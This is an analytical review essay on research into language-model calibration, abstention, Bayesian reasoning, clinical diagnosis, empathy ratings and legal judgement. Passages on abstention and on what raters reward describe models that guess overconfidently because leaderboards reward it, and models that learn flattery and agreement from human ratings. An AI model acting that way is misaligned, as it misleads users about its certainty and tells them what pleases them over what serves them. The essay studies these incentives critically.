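The researchers then trained the model on the factual questions without giving it the answers. For each question, the model produced several answers, and the training treated the most common one as correct. The confidence target for each answer was the share of attempts that agreed with it. This cut the calibration error to 0.290. But this kind of training can make the answers converge until every attempt gives the same wrong answer with nearly 100% confidence. To slow this down, the researchers took the targets from earlier rounds of training instead of the current one.

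### Declining to answer

A model can have poorly calibrated percentages and still know when to abstain, so some tests measure abstention directly. In one of these, AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86%, according to the website Live in the Future. These figures add up to more than 100% because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't get right. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and declined about six. (Live in the Future divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.5 false answers for every correct one, but the ratio is really about 0.65.)

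The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model with GPT-5.5's accuracy and Claude's hallucination rate would make about 15 mistakes per 100 questions, compared with 37 for GPT-5.5, but the two would tie on a leaderboard that counted only right answers. Such large differences between models from the same period suggest that frequent guessing is avoidable. These figures are second-hand, and all three companies have since released newer models.

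Abstention tests usually need questions with known answers, which are scarce in specialised parts of medicine and law. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about concepts that don't exist, so any details a model supplies must be false. The paper reports that models behave similarly when asked about rare concepts that do exist.

Training models to reason may make them less likely to abstain from answering when they should. Damani and colleagues cite results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test that includes unanswerable questions, in which such training often had this effect. We would expect this if the training rewarded only right answers.

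### The machine or the incentives?

The HotpotQA experiment is the best evidence that incentives cause much of the problem. When Damani and colleagues changed what they rewarded but kept the model and questions the same, the model went from near-constant certainty to good calibration. A small language model can evidently learn to state its confidence accurately on a familiar kind of question.

The reason this skill carries over so poorly is less clear. The model may have learned clues that work only for one kind of question. On HotpotQA, for example, it could learn to lower its confidence when a relevant paragraph was missing, but trivia questions come without any paragraphs. If so, training on a wider range of tasks should help. These experiments used models with only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may generalise better.

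Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that a model often has the information it needs to detect gaps in its knowledge. Their model learned to lower its confidence on factual questions without being shown any correct answers, so disagreements among its own answers must have contained useful evidence of those gaps.

Some errors leave no such evidence. A model that learned a false claim from thousands of web pages may repeat it every time, with high confidence however researchers measure it. Rewarding honesty can teach the model to be less sure about subjects where it often makes such mistakes, but can't show it which claim is false. The model needs new information to find that out, such as a reliable source to check, just as people do with false things they have always believed.

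Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training a large model to state its confidence accurately on hundreds of kinds of task, then testing it on kinds it had never seen. If it were still far too confident, a limitation of the model itself would be a more likely cause than the incentives. Developers have a reason not to try this on their main products, because a model that learned to say "I don't know" more often could rank lower on any leaderboard that gives no credit for that answer.

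## Do models weigh new evidence and seek what is missing?

To correct a false belief, a model needs new information and must then change its belief by the right amount, which Bayes' rule gives. Suppose that 1% of people have a condition, and that a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 9% of people without it. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the condition and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 9% chance of having the condition (9 out of 98).

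In symbols,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)].

Here H is the hypothesis that the person has the condition, and E is the evidence, a positive test result. P(H) is the probability of H before the test, or the "prior", and P(H | E) is the probability of H after the positive result.

The rule is simpler with odds. The odds before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely for someone with the condition as for someone without it (90% against 9%), so it multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99. If a second test, with errors unrelated to the first test's, also came back positive, the odds would rise to 100 to 99, or about 50%. The order of the results doesn't affect the final odds.

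A language model can do this arithmetic easily when the question supplies the three percentages, but people rarely have them. A doctor has to judge from experience how common an illness is and how often it causes a particular symptom, and a model has to get those figures from what it has learned.

### Everyday guesses

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 210 everyday inferences in a dataset called ProbCOPA. One example is judging how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. They recruited 328 English speakers online, who each rated the likelihood of up to 30 inferences on a scale from 0 to 100. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 25 to 30 ratings for each inference. A second group rated 30 of the same inferences, and its average ratings had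 a correlation of 0.98 with the first group's.

The researchers then asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, each of the same questions 30 times. The models mostly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely. They differed on the cases in between, where people's ratings were often near the middle of the scale but the models' rarely were. GPT-5 gave middle ratings more often than the other models. The models' answers also varied less than people's on almost every question.

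More reasoning did not help when Kamath and colleagues tested its effect on a sample of 30 inferences. No model's median answer changed significantly between low and high reasoning settings. The models did consider alternatives. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 had to judge whether a pale girl's father read her a story, it noted in its reasoning that he might give her medicine or take her to a doctor instead. The researchers found similar passages in 90 of the 100 pieces of reasoning they read.

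None of these questions has a known right answer, so a model that disagrees with people is not necessarily wrong. Finding out would require data on how often traffic gets worse after an accident. The difference in variation is also hard to interpret, because a model's 30 answers all come from the same system, while the human answers come from 30 people with different experiences. One person who answered the same question 30 times would probably also vary less than 30 people do.

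The absence of mid-range probabilities is more worrying, since it resembles the overconfidence that models show on questions with known answers. A prior that is too extreme also distorts later estimates. Suppose the right prior for a bacterial infection is 50%, and a blood test gives a result that is four times as likely without an infection as with one. The probability of infection should fall to 20%. A model that started at 90% and applied Bayes' rule correctly would still end up at 69%.

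### Probabilities that don't add up

Researchers can test one part of this skill without knowing any right answers, by checking whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. If it bets on those figures, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It will spend $1.30 and get back $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a forecaster is "coherent" if nobody can make one against it.

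Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events drawn from data on stock returns, then calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. The models' answers were substantially incoherent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase the incoherence about tenfold.

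The way researchers obtain a probability also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, in September 2026. Each of 160 short texts had three possible labels. For example, a statement could follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%.

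| System | Average gap from 100% | Answered "no" to both | Answered "yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 1 of 480 pairs | 31 |
| Qwen, from the probability of its first token | 29.3 points | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, from the percentage it stated | 12.2 points | 10 | 47 |

Qwen leaned towards "no" by one method and towards "yes" by the other. Some of the incoherence must therefore come from how the researchers read the model's probabilities, as with the methods for measuring confidence that Matta and colleagues compared. Jev did better, but when asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that added up to 114% on average rather than 100%.

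Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off, so their result may not apply to reasoning models. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) tested GPT-5, a reasoning model, in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They reused questions from an earlier study that asked Americans, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. GPT-5 answered the questions 553 times, each time given the age, gender, education and region of one of the original participants.

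People often broke the rules of probability in that study. Some rated a combination, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more likely than either win alone. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination above one of its parts, but never above both. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 was more coherent than people with no special training. However, GPT-5 came out nearly five years after the election, so its training data may have included the result in each state, which would make it easier to give consistent answers.

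Coherence is only a minimum requirement. As Li and colleagues point out, a system that gave each of the three labels a probability of one third would pass all their tests and be useless, much like Doctor A with the feverish patients. But training does seem able to make language models more coherent. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on texts they had generated themselves, and the models' beliefs gradually became more coherent.

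### Learning what a traveller wants

A model can have coherent beliefs and still fail to learn from evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of learning by having models recommend flights to a simulated traveller over five rounds. In each round, the model recommended one of three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and was then told which one the traveller preferred. The traveller never gave reasons, so the model had to infer from these choices how much each feature mattered to the traveller.

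The researchers compared the models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which uses Bayes' rule. It starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely. If the traveller picks an expensive direct flight over a cheap one with two stops, the program rules out the preferences that would have led him to choose the cheap flight and raises the probability of the rest. The researchers could calculate these probabilities exactly because there were so few possibilities, but exact calculation can become impractical in larger problems.

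The table shows how often each assistant chose the traveller's favourite from new sets of three flights. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round, and some learned nothing. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the test to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often rely on a rule of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. People improved more than most of the models, but they also finished far behind the Bayesian Assistant.

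This looks like a plateau in the models' ability to learn, so Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations. For comparison, they trained other copies on the flights the travellers actually preferred. Training on the preferred flights raised Gemma's accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 61%, while training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations raised it to 76%.

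This may seem odd because the Bayesian Assistant is often wrong, especially in early rounds. A likely explanation is that its recommendations always follow from the evidence so far. In the first round, the conversation contains no evidence of which flight this traveller will prefer, so training on the right answer rewards the model for a guess it could not justify. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guess instead shows the model what it should conclude from the available information.

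The skill carried over to other tasks. This training covered only flights, but Gemma's accuracy also rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% in a simulated web shop with real products. The web shop is the more important test, because shoppers can want so many different things that the researchers could not easily write a Bayesian program for it.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as the travellers. All the assistants did worse than before, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. But the trained models now did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which calculates as if travellers always follow their preferences, so a single careless choice can cause large errors.

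### Beliefs inside the model

A model that imitates a Bayesian program may not have learned to reason like one, because it might have picked up a shortcut that gives the same recommendations. To investigate this, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, trained probes on Qiu and colleagues' models. Probes are simple programs that try to read a model's beliefs from the numbers it computes while processing a conversation.

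The probes recovered estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions of Gemma, more accurately from the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant. They found almost no such estimates in the original model. When Tsvilodub and colleagues altered these internal estimates, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations changed, so it was using them at least to some extent.

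The model trained on right answers had less accurate beliefs than the Bayesian-trained model and made poorer use of them. When the researchers copied the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into it, its recommendations improved but were still not as good as that model's. The two also made different kinds of mistakes. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%. For the model trained on right answers, those figures were 48% and 26%.

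Changing the order of the first four rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, reports that ordinary language models' predictions often depend on the order in which they see examples.

Qiu and colleagues changed only the training, and the models improved past the plateau in the flight task. This is good evidence that the models' design did not cause the plateau. But all the models they trained were small, with at most nine billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Larger models may already learn better from evidence, given the 58% for Llama 3 70B, and if so, they may gain less from this kind of teaching.

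### Choosing what to find out

The flight task gives the model evidence automatically, but a doctor has to decide which tests to order. A test is useful for treatment only if its result could change what the doctor does. Suppose she gives antibiotics whenever the chance of a bacterial infection is above 20%, and her patient's chance is 50%. A test that will move it to either 40% or 60% won't help her decide, because she will give antibiotics after either result. A test that will move it to either 10% or 90% could spare the patient an unnecessary drug.

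To choose a test, she also needs a differential diagnosis, which is a list of illnesses that might explain the symptoms. She is unlikely to test for an illness that she leaves off the list.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical manual. Each case unfolded in stages. The model first chose possible illnesses from a list, then which tests to run, then the final diagnosis and the treatment. Each model went through every case three times, and medical students marked the answers.

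The models were generally best at final diagnosis, with an accuracy above 90% according to 24x7 Magazine. They were worse at choosing tests and worst at differential diagnosis, where they often gave a fully correct answer less than 20% of the time. Rao and colleagues concluded that language models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them.

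The models have a real weakness here, but the 80% figure makes it look much worse than it is. To get a question right, a model had to include every correct option and leave out every wrong one. If a question lists ten illnesses and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, it will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), assuming its errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic tests. In another part of the analysis, which appears to give partial credit, accuracy on differential diagnosis was only about 8 percentage points lower than on choosing tests, and 21 points lower than on final diagnosis.

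The study's summary score has a similar problem, because it exaggerates the differences between models. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on five kinds of question on a five-sided chart and measured the area inside. A model that gets 90% on everything fills 81% of the chart, and one that gets 80% fills 64%. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.78. But ranking the models by simple accuracy gives almost the same order.

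The study did not test any doctors, so it can't support claims about how they differ from the models. Differential diagnosis comes first, when there is least information, so doctors might find it the hardest stage too. The cases also continued in the same way whatever tests a model picked, so a model that ordered the wrong scan still saw the right results at the next stage. The study therefore measured whether models could recognise useful tests on a list, not whether they could reach a diagnosis by themselves.

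### Reasoning switched on

Rao and colleagues also turned off web search, and turned off reasoning in every model that had a setting for it, so the study does not show what those models can do at their best. Some of the others, such as OpenAI's o1, always reason before they answer. Models designed for reasoning scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.67 for the rest. This suggests that reasoning helps, but the reasoning models were also newer on the whole, so they may have done better for other reasons. A cleaner test would run each model on the same cases with reasoning on and off.

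*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares newer models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two physicians on the same prenatal diagnosis exam. One physician was in mid-career and the other was a chief physician. The models did at least as well as both on questions that tested recall, and matched or beat the mid-career physician overall. But on questions that described a patient's history and test results, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind the chief physician. This supports the idea that models are better at remembering medicine than at applying it to a patient, although a single excellent doctor is a narrow basis for comparison.

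*Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023), an earlier study by some of Rao's team, found the same pattern in 36 cases from the same manual. ChatGPT got 72% of the answers right overall and 77% of the final diagnoses, and did worst at the initial differential diagnosis. The 21 models in the new study had overall accuracies between 81% and 90%.

Rao and colleagues see models' weakness in differential diagnosis as a limitation that has persisted through several generations. But a skill can remain the weakest while improving as fast as the others. To show a plateau, they would need to show that differential diagnosis scores had stopped rising on the same cases, marked in the same way.

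Script concordance tests come closer to measuring the step that Bayes' rule describes. For each question, a doctor reads a case, a suspected diagnosis and one new fact, then rates how far the fact should raise or lower her suspicion, usually from −2 to +2. The credit for each answer depends on how many experienced doctors on a panel chose it. If six of ten panel members chose +1, three chose +2 and one chose 0, +1 earns a full point, +2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth.

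This format gives partial credit and doesn't require an agreed right answer. A model that overreacted to every new fact would lose points, but so would a doctor whose judgement was better than the panel's. The test can therefore show whether a model reasons like experienced doctors, but not whether it has surpassed them.

### Poker and hidden cards

In poker, other players choose what evidence to reveal. A large bet suggests a strong hand, but a player with a weak hand may bet the same amount to make her hand look strong.

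The right amount of bluffing follows from a short calculation. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and Ann bets another $100. Bob can fold, or he can pay $100 to see her cards. If he pays, he wins $200 when she is bluffing and loses $100 when she is not. (We can assume that he beats only a bluff.) If b is the share of her bets that are bluffs, he breaks even when

200b = 100(1 − b),

so b is one third. If Ann bluffs more often than that, Bob gains by always paying. If she bluffs less often, he can safely fold. At exactly one third, he can't exploit her even if he knows her strategy.

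Computers are very good at poker. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Both developed their strategies largely by playing against themselves, and neither was a language model.

Language models now play poker too, for example in Game Arena, a series of contests run by Google's Kaggle platform. Beating other language models doesn't show how a model would do against a professional or against Pluribus. Even if every language model played badly, that would show at most a limit on language models that play without help, not on machines in general, because other machines had already beaten the best human players.

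Poker is also a small world in Savage's sense. The deck has 52 cards, the rules never change and everyone knows what a win is worth, so a program can practise on millions of hands that resemble the ones it will face. A doctor has no comparable simulator for patients, and the list of possible illnesses may be incomplete.

A language model could hand the calculation to a specialised program, much as it can write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate how much a traveller cared about each feature of a flight, then had a separate program use those ratings to choose one. This generally worked better than asking the models to recommend a flight directly. However, someone first had to decide which features mattered and how to combine them. That is much harder for shopping, where a customer might want anything from a machine-washable shirt to furniture that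 is easy to assemble.

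## Do empathy and judgement about people keep improving?

A patient who says she is fine may be frightened, and her doctor has to guess how she feels and decide what to say. People call this skill empathy, but they use the word for at least three things: reading someone's state correctly, responding in a way they find caring, and actually caring.

*Tool or Companion?*, a paper on the psychological harm that chatbots can cause, separates understanding another person's feelings ("cognitive empathy") from sharing them ("affective empathy") and from wanting to help ("empathic concern"). A con artist can read his victim's feelings and sound kind without caring about her, and a father who loves his son can still misread him and say something hurtful.

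Researchers can test how well a model reads feelings if they have a trustworthy answer to compare with its guess, and they can find out whether a reply seems caring by asking the person who received it. But no test of written replies can show whether a model cares, because a model that didn't care could write the same words as one that did. Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement depends on caring, so these tests can't show which of the two a model is doing.

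### Naming the feeling

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six language models on five standard emotional intelligence tests. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores come from the studies that originally validated the tests, mostly on students.

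| What the test asks for | People | GPT-4 | o1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best action in an upsetting situation | 52% | 75% | 83% | 78% |
| The emotion someone probably feels | 60% | 72% | 85% | 78% |
| The two emotions someone feels together or in turn | 67% | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| One's own thoughts after a setback at work | 56% | 87% | 89% | 86% |
| One's own response to an upset colleague or client | 45% | 82% | 74% | 75% |
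| Average | 56% | 79% | 84% | 81% |

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. The last two tests ask people what they would think or do, which may not be what they consider best. Someone who admits that she would think her boss is always unfair loses marks for it. A model has no boss, so it probably doesn't lose marks this way. On the test about setbacks, the test-taker picks two of four thoughts, two of which are right, so random choices would average 50%. People scored only 56%, perhaps because many of them answered honestly.

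The answer keys are another difficulty. Experts chose the answers for the first test, and most of the other keys came from theories of emotion or conflict. If a key contains mistakes, a model that has learned the same theories as the test's designers can score higher than one that understands people perfectly.

The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, since the full lists for three of the tests are online. But memory probably doesn't fully explain their scores, because they did best on the questions about setbacks, which are under copyright. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and people found few of its scenes very similar to the originals. When 467 people took an original test and its new version, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on GPT-4's versions.

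Despite that near-tie, results differed widely between the tests. People scored 93% on GPT-4's version of the first test and 69% on the original. On the test of combined emotions, they scored 47% on GPT-4's version and 68% on the original. A low score on GPT-4's version could mean that the questions were hard or that the answers it marked as correct were wrong.

These questions all describe the situation plainly and list the possible answers. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that in real conversations the clues are often ambiguous or missing. The tests also give no credit for saying that Alfonso is 70% likely to feel relief and 20% likely to feel joy, so they can't measure whether a model's confidence about someone's feelings matches its accuracy.

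### Replies to patients

In an early study of how caring a chatbot seems, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) put 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum to a 2022 version of ChatGPT. A verified doctor had already answered each question on the forum. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without knowing who had written which, and they preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 judgements. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the empathy of ChatGPT's answers 3.65 on average and that of the doctors' answers 2.15.

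The doctors were volunteers answering strangers. One of them told someone who had splashed bleach in an eye, "Sounds like you will be fine," then advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry to hear about the accident and gave much longer instructions. A doctor writing to a patient she has known for years might do better than the volunteers.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' answers, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62.0%. Length, or the effort that goes with it, seems to explain part of the result. It could explain more, because even that quarter averaged at most 208 words (four times 52), still fewer than ChatGPT's answers. Ayers and colleagues did not hold ChatGPT to human length, as the persuasion experiments did with their AI, and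 they warn that their raters may have mistaken length for empathy. The raters were also co-authors of the study.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who also rated the chatbot higher. This time the researchers also varied who participants thought had written each reply. Participants found a reply more empathetic if they thought a doctor had written it, whoever the real author was. Chatbot replies attributed to a doctor got the highest ratings.

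Telling people that a response came from an AI doesn't always cancel the AI's advantage. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 people read about someone's experience and compared responses to it. Participants rated the AI's responses as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and the AI kept its lead over human writers when participants knew which responses came from it. But these participants were judging comfort meant for somebody else. The finding in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* comes from people who could choose whose empathy to receive.

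So an AI system can be ahead or behind depending on whether researchers count ratings or choices. Some philosophers doubt that either measure settles the matter. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is worth something even to a child who doesn't believe in it. On that view, people might be wrong either to turn down a chatbot's comfort or to enjoy it.

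### What raters reward

The researchers who repeated Ayers and colleagues' comparison also counted habits in the replies. The chatbot offered more validation, praised patients more often for seeking help and gave fewer direct instructions. These habits can help a nervous patient, and doctors learn some of them too, but a flatterer would also behave this way.

Suppose a man writes that his sister missed his birthday party and he never wants to speak to her again. One chatbot replies that his anger makes perfect sense and offers to help him write to her. Another says it is sorry he was hurt and asks whether she knew the date. He may well rate the first reply higher, even if the second would have spared him a long quarrel. If developers train a model on such ratings, it will learn to agree with people, much as a model learns to bluff when raters favour confident answers.

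A rater also can't reward a skill she doesn't recognise. For example, a patient might ask about poor sleep and mention in passing that he finishes a bottle of wine most evenings. A perceptive reply would include a gentle question about the drinking. A rater who missed the clue might find the question intrusive and mark the reply down, so a model that was better at reading people than its raters could score worse than one that was only as good as they were.

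Hiding the author's name may not make the ratings fair either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, doctors outperformed ChatGPT. Three groups of evaluators looked at 70 chatbot answers and recognised the AI in 209 of 210 cases, so their opinion of AI could have raised or lowered their ratings. Using a language model as the rater would bring back the problem of length, since *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research that found a bias towards wordy answers when models act as judges.

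Flattery is less likely to improve patients' outcomes than their first impressions. Researchers could randomly assign patients to receive replies from a doctor or a chatbot, then check six months later whether the patients had taken their medicine, kept their appointments and felt less alone. A good first impression may not last, as the persuasion experiments found with changes of opinion.

### Room at the top of the scale

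In Schlegel and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o1 averaged 84% and its older GPT-4 averaged 79%. The newer model scored higher on four of the five tests but eight points lower on responding to upset colleagues and clients, a difference of fewer than two questions out of 20. This fits gradual improvement, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old.

Another test, the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, leaves hardly any room for higher scores. People taking it describe how they and another character would feel in a series of scenes. French men average about 56 points and French women about 59. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports that GPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97 out of 100, so a later model could gain at most three points, even if it read feelings far better than GPT-4.

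Comparisons with doctors on Reddit stopped being useful for measuring progress even sooner, because the ChatGPT of 2022 had already beaten the doctors. Ratings can still separate one model from another, however. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* had assessors judge answers to Reddit health questions in ten respects, including empathy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat the doctors on empathy, but only Gemini's answers were judged empathetic in more than 90% of ratings. GPT-5 came out nearly three years after the ChatGPT that Ayers and colleagues tested, so a newer model does not automatically get near-perfect marks for empathy. OpenAI may have wanted a less effusive style, which raters would see as less empathetic.

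In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, a study of answers for young melanoma survivors, ChatGPT scored 6.36 for understanding and trust but 5.35 for emotional responsiveness. Copilot and Gemini also scored lower on emotional responsiveness. The models therefore haven't reached the top of every scale.

The evidence suggests that AI systems have become somewhat better at reading feelings in short written scenes, and that the tests are becoming too easy to measure further gains. It does not establish a plateau in either reading feelings or responding to them. To look for one, researchers would have to give each new model the same unfamiliar and much harder cases, and get the correct answers from the people whose feelings the model is judging.

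### Sympathy and the law

Judges also have to make decisions about people and give reasons. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal in a real war-crimes case. Between versions of the case, they varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and changed legally irrelevant details in the description of the defendant.

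The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, or about seven judges if each defendant had 16. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

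In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, the opposite of what the judges had done. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but it still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant.

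This could mean either that the judges were fallible or that they were wiser than the machine, according to a *Washington Post* column reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

The argument for using AI is that two people who did the same thing should get the same verdict. The judges' behaviour is harder to defend because a lawyer can't appeal against a reason that the judge never gave. Few people would call it wise to favour more attractive defendants, but *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* cites a finding that such defendants have received milder outcomes in criminal cases.

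The case for the judges is that most people would rather have an experienced judge than a student, and that experience may teach a judge when a strict reading of the law would be unjust. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI system Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, makes this case and concludes that the model lacks judgement. In an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that this is because a model learns from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out what really moved the judges. This is a version of the argument about tacit knowledge, and the judges' silence about the defendant is a good example of what the written record omits.

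However, the war-crimes experiment can't show that the judges were wise, because it varied only details that were supposed to be irrelevant. A better experiment would compare a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital with a charming driver who speeds because he is late for lunch. A wise judge would be lenient only in the first case. A judge who was lenient in both would be soft-hearted, and a model that was lenient in neither would be too rigid.

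The summary also claims that the model's rigidity is part of its architecture, but the failed prompts don't establish that, because prompting doesn't change the model's training. In the flight experiment, further training worked after prompting had failed.

### A perfect score

Posner and Saran published a follow-up, "Silicon Formalism", in early 2026. It uses a case, described by the law blog Lawtee in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, in which a passenger is hurt in a car accident after accepting a lift from a friend, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. Some versions of the case gave a rule for choosing (such as "use the law of the state where the accident happened"), and others gave a looser standard (such as "use the law of the state with the closest connection"). GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time, while the 61 federal judges who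 had decided the same case in an earlier experiment were right 52% of the time.

Guessing could produce that result, but so could always awarding full compensation. Klerman and Spamann reported in a 2021 working paper on the original experiment that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If the law required a cap in half the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right half the time. The judges may have been following their own idea of fairness to the injured passenger. They may also have misread the law, and Posner said in his lecture that some made factual or legal errors.

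Sympathy for a particular party is a less likely cause. Lawtee attributes the judges' decisions partly to it, but *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no evidence of this effect. The large effect in the war-crimes case therefore may not hold for judges in general.

GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that it can apply a legal rule to a clear set of facts. It is little evidence of how well the model judges cases that no rule settles, because the researchers relied on the law to determine the correct answers. No later model can score above 100%, so this test, too, can no longer measure improvement. The GPT-4o study used a different case, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress between the models.

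Sentencing has no such key, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. It found that every model it tested was closer to that average than the judges were, and it suggests that models can therefore be more accurate than judges. But being near the average shows only that a model is less noisy than individual judges. The judges may share a bias, which this benchmark can't detect. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and a model gives 7. The model is one year from the average of 6, while the judges are 2.4 years from it on average. If the right sentence were 3 years, the model would be wrong by 4 years and the judges by only 3.4 on average.

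Human judges may also weigh fewer factors than they claim to. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on bail in which a simple rule using only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants. In American trademark cases, courts list up to thirteen factors but appear to use two. This evidence weakens the claim that a model falls short because it can't match judges' careful balancing of many considerations. Using few factors doesn't make the judges' decisions bad, since simple rules can work well under uncertainty, as when one outperformed Google Flu Trends.

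Posner still prefers a person for close calls. In his lecture he said that if a case came down to a coin toss, a human should toss the coin, so that people could argue about the result. People can question a judge and hold her responsible, which is a reason to keep human judges even if a model decides just as well. But that doesn't imply that models will stop getting better at deciding cases. To test whether they are improving, researchers would need cases in which experienced judges, working separately, agreed that a rule should give way and could explain why. They could then give each new model those cases, along with similar ones in which the rule should stand.

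## Where has open-ended reasoning stalled?

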